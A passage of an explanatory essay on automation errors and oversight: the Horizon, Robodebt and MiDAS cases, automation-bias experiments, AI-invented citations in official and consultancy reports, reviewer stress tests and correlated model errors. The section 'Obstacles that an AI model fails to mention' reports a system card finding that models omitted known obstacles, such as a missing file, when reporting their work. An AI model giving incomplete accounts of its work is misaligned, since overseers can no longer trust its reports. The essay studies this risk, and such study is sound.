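People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won, but a successful appeal cancelled one person's debt and left the method in place for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first decisions, and that the benefits agency set up a system for bringing such cases to senior officials. It also recommended better ways for front-line staff to report problems, and a rule against collecting a debt while someone is disputing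 it. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the commission found people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. So part of the problem was a failure to act on a known error, and more accurate software would not have fixed that failure.

The scheme ended in November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled averaging unlawful. By then the government had claimed A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count, more than 500,000 victims. The government had collected about A$750 million of the money it claimed. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging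 to zero, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024). The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and automated fraud findings. It introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared people's benefit claims with their employers' reports. If the two differed, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. After ten days without a reply, it could issue a finding of fraud that no employee had looked at. It also sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, which produces the same kind of mistake as Robodebt's averages.

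The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. People had 30 days to appeal, but some first heard of the accusation when money was missing from their pay.

The state later reviewed the fraud findings it had made up to August 2015, and its results are a closer measure of how much a person helps than anything in the other two cases. The review found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the software made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which employees had some part. If the two groups of cases were similar, the employees' involvement roughly halved the error rate, but the groups may well have differed, since the agency did not assign cases to employees at random. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence, may be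 one reason so many findings were wrong even when an employee was involved. The employees may also have lacked the time or the records to reach a different conclusion.

The two groups together contain about 44,000 false findings. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the victims could sue for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

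### Errors that other people pay for

For most of Horizon's history, its errors cost the Post Office very little. If Horizon showed a false shortfall of £2,000, the postmaster paid in £2,000 and the accounts balanced. The roughly 580 postmasters in the High Court case claimed about £18 million in losses, or £31,000 each on average. If someone had asked Post Office executives in 2005 how software errors affected their organisation, they might have sincerely answered that there was no effect worth mentioning.

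The Post Office survived these errors but did not absorb them, because absorbing an error means preventing serious harm to anyone, including people outside the organisation. Much of the reassuring evidence about faulty information doesn't distinguish between surviving errors and absorbing them. The spreadsheet interviews relied on people inside organisations, who could report only the losses and bad decisions they knew of. The observation that most businesses survive despite their errors has the same weakness, since a business can survive because its customers or suppliers bear the harm.

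Who pays for an error also affects whether an organisation finds it. In January 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it had lost about $92 million because someone had entered a wrong date when calculating the benchmark it has to follow. The loss was only 0.006% of the $1.5 trillion fund, but the fund still identified the cause. The Post Office had much less reason to look into false shortfalls, because they brought in money. When a postmaster reported a phantom cheque in 2013, a senior official advised against investigating without more details and wrote that "we have enough on with people asking us to look at things".

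This can happen even at an honest company. Suppose its billing software overcharges 1,000 customers by $100 each and undercharges another 1,000 by the same amount. Staff investigate the missing revenue and correct 90% of the undercharges, but they learn of overcharges only when customers complain, so they correct just 10% of those. The remaining 100 undercharges cost the company $10,000, and the remaining 900 overcharges earn it $90,000. Because the errors leave the company $80,000 ahead, someone judging the software by the company's accounts could conclude that it was working well.

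This limits Narayanan and Kapoor's commercial argument, though they want regulators to step in where companies can pass on their costs. But all three cases happened in public bodies, which also had the power to collect. A benefit claimant can't switch governments the way a customer who gets a wrong bill can sometimes switch companies.

The Horizon errors eventually became very expensive, but mostly for taxpayers. In 2026 a parliamentary committee found that Fujitsu had admitted a moral obligation to contribute to redress but had not yet paid anything, The Justice Gap reports. Police are focusing on 15 suspects, but files for charging decisions may not be ready until late 2027 or early 2028, Rowe writes in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. A manager deciding whether to check a figure has very little reason to do so if the consequences come 20 years later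 and fall on somebody else.

### Whether eventual correction is good enough

An optimist could reply that outside checks eventually corrected all three errors. Journalists and members of parliament took up the postmasters' complaints, courts ruled against the Post Office and the Australian government, and Michigan reviewed its own findings. How well an organisation absorbs errors may depend on these outside checks as much as on its own staff.

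| System | Start | Main correction | Time taken | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999 | High Court ruling, 2019 | 20 years | £1.73 billion paid by September 2026; applications close in 2027 |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Scheme ended, November 2019 | Over 4 years | Debts cancelled; A$587 million in compensation agreed |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | State stopped automatic findings, 2015 | About 2 years | About $21 million refunded; $20 million settlement in 2022 |

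An organisation absorbs an error, as defined here, only if it reverses the effects in time. A refund of a few hundred dollars after two years may meet that test for some people. A prison sentence, a bankruptcy or the loss of a home can't be reversed, and three of the 42 people whose appeals the court decided in 2021 had already died. Outside correction limited how many more people these systems harmed, but for most of the victims, it compensated them for damage already done.

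Some of these errors may have lasted longer partly because they were harder to identify. Robodebt applied a single formula to hundreds of thousands of people within a few years, so a lawyer could challenge the formula without knowing anything about the software. Horizon had many separate faults that produced different amounts in different branches, and the Post Office did not tell postmasters about them, even in branches it knew were affected. Three cases are too few to confirm this, but if it is right, rare and irregular errors can last much longer than crude ones.

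Outside checks can also discourage an organisation from looking for errors itself. The internal report of 2010 considered an independent review of Horizon, but warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that the appearance of doubt would halt all its prosecutions and raise questions about past convictions. The duty to disclose evidence, which exists partly so that courts can discover mistakes, became an argument against looking for them. The Post Office did not appoint a reviewer until 2012.

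Australia had several further checks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme devoted a section of its report to those that "did not or could not" stop the scheme, including government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner. None of them could help much if it saw only individual cases or if officials did not act on its advice.

The three cases are also a sample biased in two opposite directions. Governments use automatic calculations for taxes, pensions and parking fines, and most of these systems have caused no comparable scandal, so the cases can't show that binding outputs usually end badly. But the sample also includes only errors that somebody eventually uncovered, and some similar errors have probably never come to light. Before Horizon, some British postmasters used an accounting program called Capture, which may also have produced false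 shortfalls. The government had paid its victims more than £9 million by September 2026, but did not announce an independent investigation into other pre-Horizon software until that October, more than 20 years after Horizon had replaced it.

### How often AI outputs take effect without a human decision

These cases support the claim that binding outputs are more dangerous, but a person in the process gives little protection unless they have evidence from another source and a reason to use it. It would therefore be useful to know how many AI outputs take effect without any human decision, and how many others get only a nominal one.

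The surveys from 2025 and 2026 count companies rather than outputs. PYMNTS found that 20% of large US companies were willing to let AI agents complete tasks, but that figure includes companies that would still require approval, so the share that would let agents act alone must be smaller. In the Census Bureau's research, at most about a third of the firms that used AI used it to replace work. These figures are fairly reassuring about what companies formally allow, but an insurer whose agent settles 200,000 small claims a year counts the same as a firm whose agent books meeting rooms.

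A survey of formal permissions would also have wrongly classed Horizon as advisory. Post Office managers could have answered truthfully that the software never prosecuted anyone and that people made every important decision. Michigan could have said the same about the 22,589 fraud findings that its employees had a part in. The most dangerous outputs may be the ones an organisation believes are advisory, because it will not have built the safeguards that an automatic system would need.

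Thorne and Collins expect something similar of spreadsheets that people build with AI. They think that whether these become a new source of disasters will depend less on the model's accuracy than on whether the person nominally in control still understands the work. They base this on other research into AI tools, because none of the failures they describe in detail began with a formula written by AI.

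Better data would have to come from records of what people did with each output. An organisation could log whether the reviewer opened the underlying evidence and how often they changed the result. A low rate of changes could mean that the outputs were accurate or that reviewers missed errors, so the organisation would also need to know how many of the approved outputs were wrong. It would also have to record who bore the consequences of each error and how long it took to correct. The Royal Commission's recommendations would make some of this possible in Australia. The commission proposed that departments tell the public when they automate decisions and let independent experts examine the rules they use, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems.

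Appeals are the easiest of these records to obtain and can be very misleading. Suppose an agency uses AI to make 100,000 decisions a year, 2,000 people appeal, and half of them win. The agency knows of 1,000 errors and might report that 99% of its decisions were right. Nobody has examined the other 98,000. If an auditor checks a random 1,000 of those and finds 50 mistakes, the agency has probably made about 4,900 more errors, and the people affected have been living with them without appealing.

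## Whether people notice when AI output is wrong

Appeals and audits find mistakes after a decision has taken effect. Before that, an organisation depends mostly on whoever reads the output to notice errors. The managers in the spreadsheet interviews relied on plausibility checks, and large errors in figures often looked strange to them. But much of what AI tools produce is text, which can be badly wrong and still look ordinary.

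### Why invented sources pass a plausibility check

If a report lists 4,000 nurses at a hospital that has 400, anyone who knows the hospital will probably question the figure. Suppose instead that the report gives the right number but adds that longer shifts do not lead to more medication errors, citing a 2019 nursing journal article that does not exist. The journal is real, and the two named authors may be real researchers in the field. A manager who expects this kind of report to have references may see them and not notice anything wrong.

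Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting which words are likely to come next. A model without a real source can still produce a likely author, title and journal. An invented reference therefore tends to look plausible, and the only reliable check is to look the article up.

Polished writing may hide other warning signs. An employee who pads out a report in a hurry often leaves gaps or clumsy sentences, while an AI tool writes equally well whether or not it has any evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language gives people too much confidence in an output, but found no studies that tested this directly.

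*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and the more advanced GPT-4 invented 18%. In a 2025 study, GPT-4o invented about a fifth, and it did worse on specialised topics than on well-known ones. All three models are long out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The difference between topics is more worrying if it persists, because few readers know a specialised literature well enough to notice that a cited article doesn't exist.

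### The flight simulator experiments

Psychologists were studying misplaced trust in computers well before chatbots existed. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, explains that the students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the instruments never did.

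Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times when it should have spoken up and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the correct information was on the same screen. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% as the group's accuracy on the unannounced events, which doesn't fit the average of 2.44. Aviation Today (2000) has the two error rates the right way round.)

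This is automation bias, and the experiment shows its two forms. People can follow a wrong instruction, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced only 81% of events when it announced 94%, but this general distrust did not prevent either error.

The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11.2 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6.2 on the 12 where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about 20% of events. But this comparison counts every event equally, and an organisation might give up 11 minor improvements to avoid one of the six mistakes.

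Skitka's group then tested remedies in an experiment with 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling the students that they had to verify. Students whose training explained automation bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

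Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning alone would not be enough evidence of a fire. What managers say in interviews about how carefully they check things may likewise not match what they do.

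### Physicians who received wrong advice

Unlike the simulator's aid, which gave short commands, a chatbot can give reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of chatbot advice in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional sources as well as recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

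Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, marked the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with some faulty advice scored 73.3%. The first group put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the groups differed by 14.0 percentage points on reasoning and 18.3 on top diagnosis.

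These averages understate the effect of the errors, because only half of the second group's cases included faulty advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, its members put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. They would then have been wrong about four times as often in those cases as physicians with good advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes a group without AI. Clinicians chose the right treatment for acute respiratory failure in 62% of cases on their own, but in 50% with an inaccurate AI system. When the system withheld advice that was likely to be wrong, they chose correctly in 55% of cases, although they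 also overlooked more cases that needed treatment. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that bad advice can lead to worse decisions than no advice.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

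The effect is much smaller in other studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, received advice from an AI system, and could then revise their estimates. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to change their minds 67 times about whether the share was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The 7% is not directly comparable with the radiologists' figures, because it includes assessments in which the advice was correct.

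*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers one explanation for such differences. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none had experts doing tasks that fitted their own work. Many of the nine paid people online to do tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and these participants may have had no reason to check carefully. That can't fully explain the results for the physicians in Pakistan, who were doing something close to their normal work, although their patients were fictitious. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work.

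Better warnings can recover part of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Unlike the "Verify" label in the simulator, which appeared beside every instruction, the traffic light could show physicians which advice to doubt, provided the other models detected the error.

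### What people do after they see an error

There is also evidence that people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They had seen the model make mistakes, and they forgave the human's mistakes more easily.

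*UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) describes a University at Buffalo study in which researchers gave more than 300 working adults a scenario where they relied on AI at work. Some read that the system was highly competent. The researchers then told participants that it had made no errors, minor errors or major ones. People tended to forgive minor errors, particularly if they had read that the system was competent, but trust fell sharply after a major error whatever they had read.

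*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with cadets at the US military academy and members of the public. Participants rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and only 9% of the public and 3.9% of the cadets followed a wrong suggestion. These percentages include people who received correct advice and so had no wrong suggestion to follow, but they still show that deference to machines is far from universal.

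The Buffalo researchers told participants about the errors, and Dietvorst's participants could compare each forecast with what had happened. Errors can be harder to discover at work, so these results may not support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will quickly stop using AI tools that make serious mistakes. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not find out for months, and someone who cites an invented article may never find out. People can therefore be harsh about the errors they see and still miss most of the others. This would lead an organisation to replace a tool that makes a few obvious mistakes with one that makes more mistakes that are harder to notice.

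People can also become suspicious too late or stop being suspicious too soon. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who were in trouble with a court for citing cases that did not exist. Their corrected brief contained more invented cases, even though they had good reason to be suspicious by then.

### Invented sources in official and consultancy reports

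In April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI and withdrew it later that month because at least six of its 67 sources did not exist. According to iAfrica, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, wrote that the most plausible explanation was that AI had generated the citations and nobody had verified them. He also promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

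Several other organisations have made the same mistake. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that AI had introduced false sources into two of its 2025 reports. In one, 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect. A 237-page study by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government, published in July 2025, examined a system for enforcing the conditions on welfare payments. It cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed a quotation to a court judgment that did not contain it. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a similar problem in a 526-page Deloitte report on healthcare staffing, for which the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid almost C$1.6 million.

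KPMG, another large consultancy, withdrew a report on the benefits of AI that contained false case studies. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* describes invented accounts of how the Swiss bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service were using AI. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* reports that GPTZero checked the 45 citations and found that only five pointed accurately to real sources. Some of the other 40 were entirely invented, and others were garbled versions of real works. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-generated text, so it has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check its findings by searching for the sources.

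| Document | Faulty references | Who found them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 | Journalists and a civil rights group | Government withdrew the draft |
| ENISA threat report | 26 of 492 | Researchers at a German institution | ENISA corrected some links |
| Deloitte's report for Australia | Several, and a false quotation | An outside researcher | Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of the fee |
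| Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador | Several | *The Independent*, a local news outlet | Deloitte corrected the citations |
| KPMG's report on AI | 40 of 45 | GPTZero | KPMG withdrew the report |

Outsiders found the errors in all five documents, and only after publication. The Canadian report had been public for six months. Reviewers at the organisations that produced the documents had missed the errors or never looked for them, and so had the two governments that paid Deloitte. The cases show that several large organisations, including one that specialises in security, had no reliable way to catch an error that takes no expertise to find. They don't show that internal reviewers usually miss invented sources, because the press doesn't report the ones that reviewers remove before publication.

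A small spot check would have had a fair chance of finding a false reference. Six of South Africa's 67 sources were false, so looking up five at random would have had a 38% chance of finding at least one, and looking up 21 would have had a chance of over 90%. ENISA's reviewer would have needed to check about 41 of the 492 footnotes for a 90% chance, while KPMG's would almost certainly have found a problem after checking two. Invented references can pass a plausibility check, but they are easy to expose by looking them up.

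Citation errors are harder to find when the article exists but doesn't support the claim, because a checker who only confirms that the article exists will miss them. In the 2023 study that George cites, 24% of GPT-4's references to real papers contained substantive errors. Public scandals about AI citations mostly involve sources that don't exist, perhaps because journalists can prove those errors quickly.

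### Whether the invented sources changed a decision

One account of the Australian case may itself contain an error. iAfrica reports that Deloitte refunded $290,000 of the $440,000 it charged, but Paoli gives $290,000 as the price of the report, and A$440,000 was worth about US$290,000 at the time. iAfrica probably mistook the full price in US dollars for the refund, which would make the refund look much larger than it was. A reader would have no reason to question a refund of two-thirds.

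Deloitte said in both countries that the corrections did not affect its findings. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it may be right. A Deloitte spokesperson in Canada said the firm had used AI only to support a small number of citations. If Deloitte had already reached a conclusion and then asked a tool for something to cite, removing the citation would not change the conclusion. The error would then resemble the spreadsheet formulas that pointed to the wrong cell but gave the right result.

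*The Independent*, however, found that the Canadian report had drawn on made-up papers for conclusions about cost-effectiveness. A conclusion that depended on such a paper needs other support. If the conclusion never depended on the paper, the citation still made it look better supported than it was, and readers who trusted the citation might otherwise have given the recommendation less weight.

South Africa's government did change a decision, by delaying its policy because the error was discovered. The error itself had not yet led to a worse policy, because the document was still a draft. There is no evidence on whether the errors in the ENISA and KPMG reports changed any decisions. Organisations may have absorbed most of these errors, largely because few important decisions depend on a single footnote, and the people who wrote and commissioned the reports deserve little credit for that.

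In a more serious case, a federal judge found that the US Department of Health and Human Services had based its teenage pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Crosscheck adds that the citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. If so, the department could not have lawfully justified the policy without them. Officials may still have chosen the policy before looking for evidence, in which case the false citations helped it take effect but did not persuade anyone to adopt it.

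### Why courts catch more of them

A judge discovered the problem in the health department's policy because somebody had challenged it in court. Lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases an opponent cites, because exposing an invented one can damage the opponent's argument and reputation. Judges may look them up too, and legal databases make this fairly easy.

The researcher Damien Charlotin tracks court cases in which someone has relied on material that AI made up. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that he had recorded about 1,800 cases worldwide, more than 1,200 of them in the United States. About 1,500 involved invented case law, about 750 misrepresented real cases and about 500 contained false quotations, with some overlap. Misrepresentation may be more common than these counts show, because an opponent has to read the real case to notice it.

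Large and prestigious firms have also missed AI errors, so expertise and money evidently don't guarantee that someone will check. Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, although it attributed some of them to clerical mistakes. A lawyer defending Anthropic in a copyright case used the company's own model, Claude, to format a reference to a real article, and it inserted a false title and false authors.

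Courts probably find more invented sources than consultancy clients do because more people are looking for them, so the 1,800 cases do not show that lawyers are more careless than consultants. Most consultancy reports have no opposing side to check them, and the client who paid for a report may prefer not to learn that it is unreliable. An organisation could gain part of the courts' advantage by assigning one employee to find fault with a report before publication. That person would need to benefit from finding errors, or at least not suffer for it.

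Opponents can't expose an error if they can't get the evidence, as postmasters found when they disputed Horizon's figures. An invented precedent is much easier to challenge than a false shortfall, since any lawyer can search for it. In a Mississippi case that Blaze News describes, both sides had cited cases that did not exist, and the judge cancelled the trial. Neither side had checked its own work, although each had a reason to check the other's.

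### Obstacles that an AI model fails to mention

A suspicious reader can look up an invented source, but to notice that an AI tool has left something out, the reader has to realise that it should have been there.

OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. OpenAI had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI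 Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied partly with how that model described its work to users.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to add up a year's travel expenses from 12 monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 and reports $1.1 million, when the correct total is $1.2 million. A manager who remembers that the previous year's total was roughly $1.15 million has no reason to object, and every figure in the report matches its source. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, someone could have found it in a few minutes.

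The blank cell that an analyst found by luck before a board meeting had the same effect. The simulator experiments also suggest that omissions are especially hard to prevent, since even training on automation bias did not help students notice the unannounced events.

The best protection is probably a record of what the answer should contain. The manager could ask the agent to list every file it opened, then check that the list covers all 12 months. A separate total from the company's bank account would also reveal the gap, much as Citigroup's balances revealed its $81 trillion mistake. Rereading the agent's report, however carefully, would not reveal it.

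### Stress tests for people who work with AI

Most of these experiments measure people at a single point in time, and they define success differently. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, November 2026) proposes a standard way to test how well people cope when AI advice gets worse. The tester measures how well someone does a task, reduces the quality of the advice, and then measures how much of that performance remains and whether it recovers.

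Liu tried the method on data from five published studies with 1,074 participants. In one study, people chose chess moves with advice from an AI system. For some of them, the share of correct advice dropped from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 trials. Before the change, this group chose a good move 69.6% of the time. That fell to 20.8% in the next five trials and rose to 32.8% in the last five, which are 30% and 47% of the earlier rate. On average, the group kept about 38% of its earlier performance. People adapted slowly, and only 8.3% of those whose scores Liu could compare in this way got back to at least 90% of their own earlier level.

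That result exaggerates the harm from bad advice. The group did well earlier partly because the advice was good, so even someone who ignored the system from the 21st trial onwards might have done worse than before. Liu's second measure avoids this problem by comparing people's answers before and after they see wrong advice on the same case.

| Task | Participants | Correct before wrong advice | Correct after it |
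|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 non-experts | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 223 professionals | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 258 people recruited online | 47.3% | 45.7% |

The trip planners had already made most of their mistakes before they saw the AI system's advice, so their low scores afterwards could, on their own, make the system look more to blame than it was. The dermatology professionals, who averaged 15.5 years in the field, lost less than the art judges, but the tasks were too different to show that expertise was the reason.

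People who ignore AI altogether would score well on a test that contained only wrong advice. In the art study, participants who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of -0.42). Liu therefore recommends reporting both results, which would help show whether a warning label or training course makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. In the fifth study, on logical reasoning, a tutorial gave people a more accurate view of their own performance but did not make them noticeably better at resisting wrong advice, so a company that judged the tutorial by a questionnaire would have thought it successful.

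Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a stress test of this kind, in which the organisation plants errors to find out whether a reviewer is still reading. The organisation would have to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed before anybody used them, and it would need to plant a lot of errors. If a reviewer catches three out of five, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With about 100 planted errors, the estimate would be accurate to within roughly ten percentage points.

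If one in every 100 outputs contained a planted error, each reviewer would have to check 10,000 outputs to see 100 errors. Planting errors more often might make reviewers more alert than they are in normal work. The trials with physicians had errors in half of the cases, and the radiologists saw wrong suggestions in almost a third of the cases after the first ten. Such experiments can't show how well people would catch an error that occurs once in 500 outputs, after months of the tool being right. A stress test in a real office could measure this, as long as the planted errors resembled the real ones, including missing files and real sources that don't support the claim.

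Liu also suggests testing whole teams by giving every member the same misleading recommendation, to see whether their discussions and procedures for raising concerns still protect the result.

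## Whether AI errors are independent or shared

A shared error is the same mistake made in many places at once because they rely on the same model, data or supplier. Organisations usually have some protection from errors because different people make different mistakes, but a shared error gets past it. If every member of a team has received the same wrong recommendation, a second opinion may only repeat the mistake.

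### Why shared errors do not cancel

Suppose a company asks 100 analysts to estimate next year's sales, and each estimate is typically off by $10 million. If the analysts err independently, their errors mostly cancel and the average is typically off by only $1 million. The errors cancel much less if the analysts have all read the same misleading market report, and a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

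*variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²*

N is the number of estimates. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of a single estimate's error, which measures its typical size, and σ² is the variance. ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of two estimates. At 0 the errors are unrelated, and at 1 they rise and fall together exactly. The formula comes from squaring the sum of all N errors. The result has N terms in which an error is multiplied by itself, each σ² on average, and N(N − 1) terms in which it is multiplied by a different error, each ρσ² on average. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average estimate.

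With σ = 10 and N = 100, independent errors give a variance of 100/100 = 1, so the typical error is also 1. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.7 + 30 = 30.7 and the typical error is about 5.5. Almost all of that variance comes from the second term, which does not depend on N, so hiring more analysts hardly reduces the error.

| Number of estimates | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
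|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Equivalently, N estimates with correlation ρ provide as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 100 analysts are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. The formula leaves out constant bias. If analysts are $5 million too optimistic on average every year, averaging their estimates doesn't remove that error.

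### When each error harms a different person

When each output decides something for a different person, as with the insurer's premiums, one mistake does not cancel out another. Correlation between mistakes then doesn't change the expected number of wrong decisions, but it does change when they happen and whom they affect.

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the office makes about 100 mistakes a year, almost always between 70 and 130. If every decision depends on a single rule that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the office makes no mistakes in most years and 10,000 in about one year out of a hundred. The long-run average is 100 a year in both cases. Staff who can correct 100 mistakes a year may be overwhelmed by 10,000. But 10,000 identical mistakes are much easier to notice, as lawyers showed when they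 challenged Robodebt's averaging formula.

Shared errors can also fall on the same person repeatedly. If five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of sound borrowers, and their errors are independent, all five refuse only one sound borrower in 100,000. If they use the same model, all five refuse one in ten. Using five different models may not solve this if they are trained on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe a small group of qualified people missing from the training data. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then reject them. A sample of 5,000 reduces the chance to 0.7%. Training more models on the same sample reduces only the mistakes caused by randomness in training.

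### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, as each question had three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

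If two models choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, that is only weak evidence that their errors are linked. A good exam question has a wrong answer that tempts almost everyone, so two students who have never met might both pick it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. Pairs among their 38 models still chose the same wrong answer modestly more often than chance would predict given these estimates.

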